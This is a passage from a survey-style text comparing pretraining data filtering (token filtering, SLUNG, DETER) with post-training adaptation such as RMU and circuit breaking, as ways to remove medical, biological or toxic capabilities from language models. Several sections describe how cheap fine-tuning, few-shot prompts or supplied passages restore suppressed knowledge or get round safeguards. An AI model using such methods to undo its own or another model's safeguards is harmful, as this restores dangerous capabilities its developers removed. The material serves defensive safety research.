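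Filtering whole documents is imprecise, as the earlier comparison of flagged replies and flagged words showed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of biology. Their document classifier flagged 18 percent of the documents in a large collection of educational web pages, but only about half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical. Only 23 percent of all documents contained no medical tokens. Dropping the flagged documents therefore discarded a lot of harmless text and still left medical sentences in the corpus.

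They tested two ways of filtering tokens instead. Suppose a training document contains "Only an idiot would read it that way" and the classifier flags "idiot". With loss masking, the model still reads the word but isn't trained to predict it. It is still trained to predict the other words, so it learns to continue "Only an idiot" with "would". With removal, a placeholder also replaces the word in the text, so the model never reads it.

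Billions of tokens are too many to label by hand, so Rathi and Radford used a larger model's internal features to label several million automatically, then trained a small classifier on those labels. The classifier had an F1 of 89 percent on web documents. They then trained language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on text filtered with the classifier.

The researchers measured the effect by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as poorly as a filtered one. For the largest model trained with token removal, it was about 1/7,000 of the computation used to train the filtered model. For document filtering, it was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and token filtering lowered biology scores only slightly. When asked how adults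 get botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

Filtering has to start early. When Rathi and Radford left the data unfiltered for the first 40 percent of training, filtering's effect was about ten times weaker. A developer who thinks of a new restriction halfway through pre-training has already lost much of filtering's advantage over adapting a pretrained model.

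### Reading toxic text without learning to write it

A model that has never seen an insult may not recognise one, which is a problem if it has to moderate comments or respond sensibly to abuse. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, propose a method called SLUNG, for "selective loss to understand but not generate". The flagged tokens stay in the text, and only their part of the loss changes:

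$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \text{ unflagged}} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \; + \sum_{i \text{ flagged}} g(x_i)$$

One version sets $g$ to zero, which is the same as loss masking, and the other uses the unlikelihood penalty. In both, the model has to predict the harmless words that follow an insult, and it can do that better if it has some representation of what the insult means.

Wang and colleagues repeated the last 4 billion tokens of OLMo 1B's training with some documents replaced, rather than training a model from scratch. OLMo 1B is an open language model whose makers had filtered toxic text out of its corpus. The replacements were Reddit discussions that had failed the original toxicity filter, and they made up 212 million tokens, about 5 percent of the total. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity. The masked version ignored the loss on definitely and possibly toxic sentences,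 while the unlikelihood version penalised only the definitely toxic ones, because penalising possibly toxic sentences made the model slightly worse.

The researchers measured recognition by training a simple classifier on each model's internal representations and testing how well it separated toxic comments from harmless ones. They measured generation by having each model continue 2,000 prompts and scoring the results with Perspective. The original OLMo 1B wrote the least toxic text but was the worst at recognising it. A model trained normally on all the Reddit text recognised toxicity better but wrote much more of it. Both versions of SLUNG recognised toxicity better than that model and wrote far less of it. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the gain came from the toxic text itself. The advantage remained after the researchers fine-tuned all the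 models to follow instructions.

The unlikelihood version had a perplexity of 17.9 on harmless Reddit text, compared with 17.1 for the masked version, though the two were equal on general text. Penalising toxic sentences apparently made the model a little worse at all informal writing. When the researchers added more toxic data in shorter runs, masking also kept the better balance between recognition and generation.

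In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors and flagged the authors' names instead of toxic text. Flagged names appeared in 34 percent of the model's answers after ordinary fine-tuning, 4 percent after masking, and 1.5 percent with the unlikelihood penalty. The share of fully correct answers fell from 28 percent to 21 percent with masking and 22 percent with the penalty. Even with masking alone, the model mostly avoided words it wasn't trained to produce and usually wrote "he" or "she" instead.

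Rathi and Radford wanted a model that knew no medicine, so this ability to learn from masked text was a drawback, and removal worked better than masking. The same ability is useful to a developer who only wants to stop a model from producing insults.

### How much fine-tuning brings a subject back

Anyone can fine-tune a model with public weights, so researchers test filtering by fine-tuning the model on the subject that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues did this with biology papers related to the material they had removed. Their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after pre-training.

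Before any fine-tuning, filtering worked about as well as circuit breaking, an adaptation method that trains LoRA matrices to scramble the model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores. Adaptations that stop harmful replies can be just as fragile. After further training on 400 ordinary instructions and answers, attacks succeeded about 40 percent of the time against a model adapted with the method in *Exclusive Unlearning*.

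Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning cost little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs would cost about 50 dollars. O'Brien and colleagues regard the data as the greater obstacle. They used an existing research collection whose makers spent over 200,000 dollars on its datasets and tests. How much the need for data would hinder a real attacker depends on how much of the relevant text is already easy to find.

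Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own test on models trained on protein sequences. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, but at most about 80 dollars in computing time even for a model with 3 billion weights.

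Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a widely used method for removing knowledge from a finished model. RMU changes a few layers in the middle of the network. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activations at one of these layers for a text $x$, $h_0(x)$ the same activations in the original model and $u$ a random vector. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \|h_\theta(x_{\text{unwanted}}) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\|h_\theta(x_{\text{other}}) - h_0(x_{\text{other}})\|^2$$

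The first term replaces the model's representation of unwanted text with noise of strength $c$, and the second keeps its representation of other text unchanged.

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the one trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with token removal needed 13 times as many. The RMU model had been by far the worst at predicting medical text before this fine-tuning, but most of that effect vanished within a few steps. A model's failure on an unwanted subject is therefore poor evidence that it has lost the knowledge.

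### Adding suppression to pre-training

Filtering gives a model no examples of what to avoid. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use some of the discarded documents for that purpose while pre-training is still going on. Like Rathi and Radford, they tried to remove medicine and keep biology. Their method works as follows:

1. A classifier scores every document for medical content, and the highest-scoring documents, amounting to 20 percent of the corpus's tokens, are left out of ordinary training.
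2. The top quarter of the discarded text, or 5 percent of the corpus, becomes the suppression set.
3. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining documents, the model takes one step on the suppression set that makes its text less likely.
4. This continues until the end of pre-training.

The first cut is deliberately broad. It catches 99 percent of medical documents, but fewer than half of the documents it discards are medical. The model would learn from any medical document the cut missed, whereas discarding a non-medical one only reduces the amount of training data. The second cut is strict, and 94 percent of the documents it selects are medical. It has to be strict because training pushes the model away from the selected documents, so each non-medical one would teach it to avoid harmless text.

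The suppression step uses negative likelihood, the loss that produced broken text when developers applied it to finished models. Here, the 50 ordinary steps between suppression steps repair most of the damage. Glarou and Jaggi also keep separate running averages of the gradients for the two kinds of step. When both kinds shared the same averages, the model lost far more of its biology knowledge. The suppression steps increase computation by about 2 percent.

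They measured recovery as Rathi and Radford did. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

| Method | 113 million weights | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
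| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER needed 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone. Its loss on general text was almost the same as the unfiltered model's, and it harmed answers about biology less than token filtering or RMU did.

The two studies' RMU results seem to conflict because they applied RMU to different starting models. Rathi and Radford tested RMU as an alternative to filtering, on a model that had already learned medicine. Fine-tuning only had to uncover that knowledge, and the RMU model recovered faster than the one trained on filtered documents. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that had trained on the filtered corpus and knew little medicine. Their RMU model recovered more slowly than the filtered model, after 0.15 million tokens instead of 0.10 million. Their figures measure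 how much RMU adds to filtering and can't be used to compare the two methods, so the factor of 14 between DETER and RMU isn't comparable to the earlier factor of 13.

At 521 million weights, Glarou and Jaggi also applied negative likelihood to the same suppression documents after pre-training, with a KL penalty to protect other abilities. Recovery then took only 1.06 times as many tokens as after filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times for DETER. Almost the same training signal produced far more durable suppression when applied throughout pre-training.

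In tests on small models, negative likelihood also worked better than six other losses, including the target from *Unilogit*. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for adaptation, where an exact target for the remaining words protected the model's behaviour. The results probably differ because ordinary pre-training keeps teaching the model what to write, so the suppression step doesn't have to.

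All of these recovery figures are small in absolute terms. At about 41,000 tokens per step, 2.09 million tokens is roughly 51 steps of fine-tuning, while filtering alone lasted for two or three. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted fine-tuning for thousands of steps, but that test checked whether the model could answer specific questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted medical papers. A model can get better at predicting papers by learning their vocabulary and style, without learning many facts.

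Glarou and Jaggi's results support this explanation. When their filtered model with 521 million weights had caught up on medical papers, it still answered medical questions no better than before fine-tuning. Token counts from this test therefore probably understate how long it takes to relearn a subject. They are more useful for comparing methods, although those comparisons are also limited because each model comes from a single pre-training run.

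In addition to filtering, O'Brien and colleagues mixed deliberately false biology documents into the last stage of training, hoping that false knowledge would be harder to overwrite than a lack of knowledge. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the model's scores on the biology test.

### Subjects and kinds of output

Most of this evidence concerns knowledge of a subject, such as medicine or virology. Adaptation usually targets a kind of output, such as insults or nudity, and filtering may work quite differently for kinds of output.

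Filtering worked very well for biology but not for toxicity, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because toxicity doesn't depend on rare facts. Knowledge of how a particular virus spreads comes from a small number of documents, so a model can't learn it if the filter removes them. But the word "idiot" appears in novels, court reports and advice on how to respond to bullies, and a model that has learned ordinary grammar can put it after "You are an". O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for harmful content. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and a prompt with a few examples of bad behaviour could make them produce it.

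Filtering can make later suppression harder. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes models trained on mixtures of a clean web corpus and posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. Models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic after pre-training, but less toxic once they were steered away from toxicity. The paper suggests that with more examples, a model represents toxicity more separately from other features, which makes it easier to suppress without affecting anything else. This is an argument for training on unfiltered data and adapting the model afterwards.

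Coalson and colleagues found that penalizing toxic tokens during pre-training made models up to three times less toxic than established methods such as DPO did. Combining the penalty with those methods reduced toxicity further, to between a tenth and a thirtieth of the level in an untreated model. These results may somewhat overstate the benefit, because the same toxicity classifier both helped choose the examples that guided the training and scored the finished models. The models were also small and trained on only a billion tokens of text, repeated four times.

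The durability results therefore carry over only partly. They are most relevant when a developer adapts a model to stop it from explaining something dangerous, since the risk is that the knowledge remains in the model. For insults, a factor of 13 or 20 in medical tokens has little relevance, because the person fine-tuning the model would be restoring a habit, which could take very few examples whether or not the developer had filtered the corpus. Filtering also doesn't guarantee that the new model never produces the content, as the refitted bell curve showed.

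### Choosing a route

Adaptation is the only practical choice for someone who downloads a model and can't afford to train another. It also suits content that nobody thought of before pre-training, such as a newly banned kind of image, and content whose harm depends on context. A model that can still recognize insults can quote one in a news summary or explain why it is offensive. Mistakes are also quick to correct. If the adapted comment-reply model starts avoiding photography, the developer can fix the flags and train again the same day.

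Filtering is most attractive for a developer who plans to release the weights, knows in advance which subject to leave out, and doesn't need the model to know about it. Even then, the model also gets worse at related subjects. Every method in Glarou and Jaggi's comparison made answers about biology worse, although the methods were meant to preserve the model's knowledge of biology.

Some methods let a developer have versions of a model both with and without a dangerous subject. Maiwald and colleagues describe work that confines knowledge of the subject to a small group of weights during pre-training, so the developer can delete those weights before release and keep a complete version for trusted users. Rathi and Radford point out that a company could also start from a filtered model and teach it the missing subject for such users, for much less than the cost of another pre-training run.

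*Pristine Models* (2026) argues for isolating unwanted concepts during the pre-training of image generators. In a test with pictures of dogs, its method reduced accuracy on the unwanted concepts to zero and scored 0.89 on a combined measure of removal and preservation. UCE, which edits a finished model, scored 0.85, the best result among methods applied after pre-training. According to the paper, developers will still need such methods for restrictions that arise after pre-training.

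Filtering can also be combined with fine-tuning. Filtering out medical knowledge doesn't determine how a model responds when a user asks about a disease. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their chat models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents did badly, refusing both kinds almost equally often. Rathi and Radford think token removal makes refusal easier because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That wouldn't help with insults, which consist mostly of familiar words.

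Adaptation can also add protection that filtering doesn't provide. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, their filtered models could use it about as well as unfiltered ones. A filtered model that can search the web could therefore look up what it never learned. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely prevented them from using the passage. But no combination of defenses they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.
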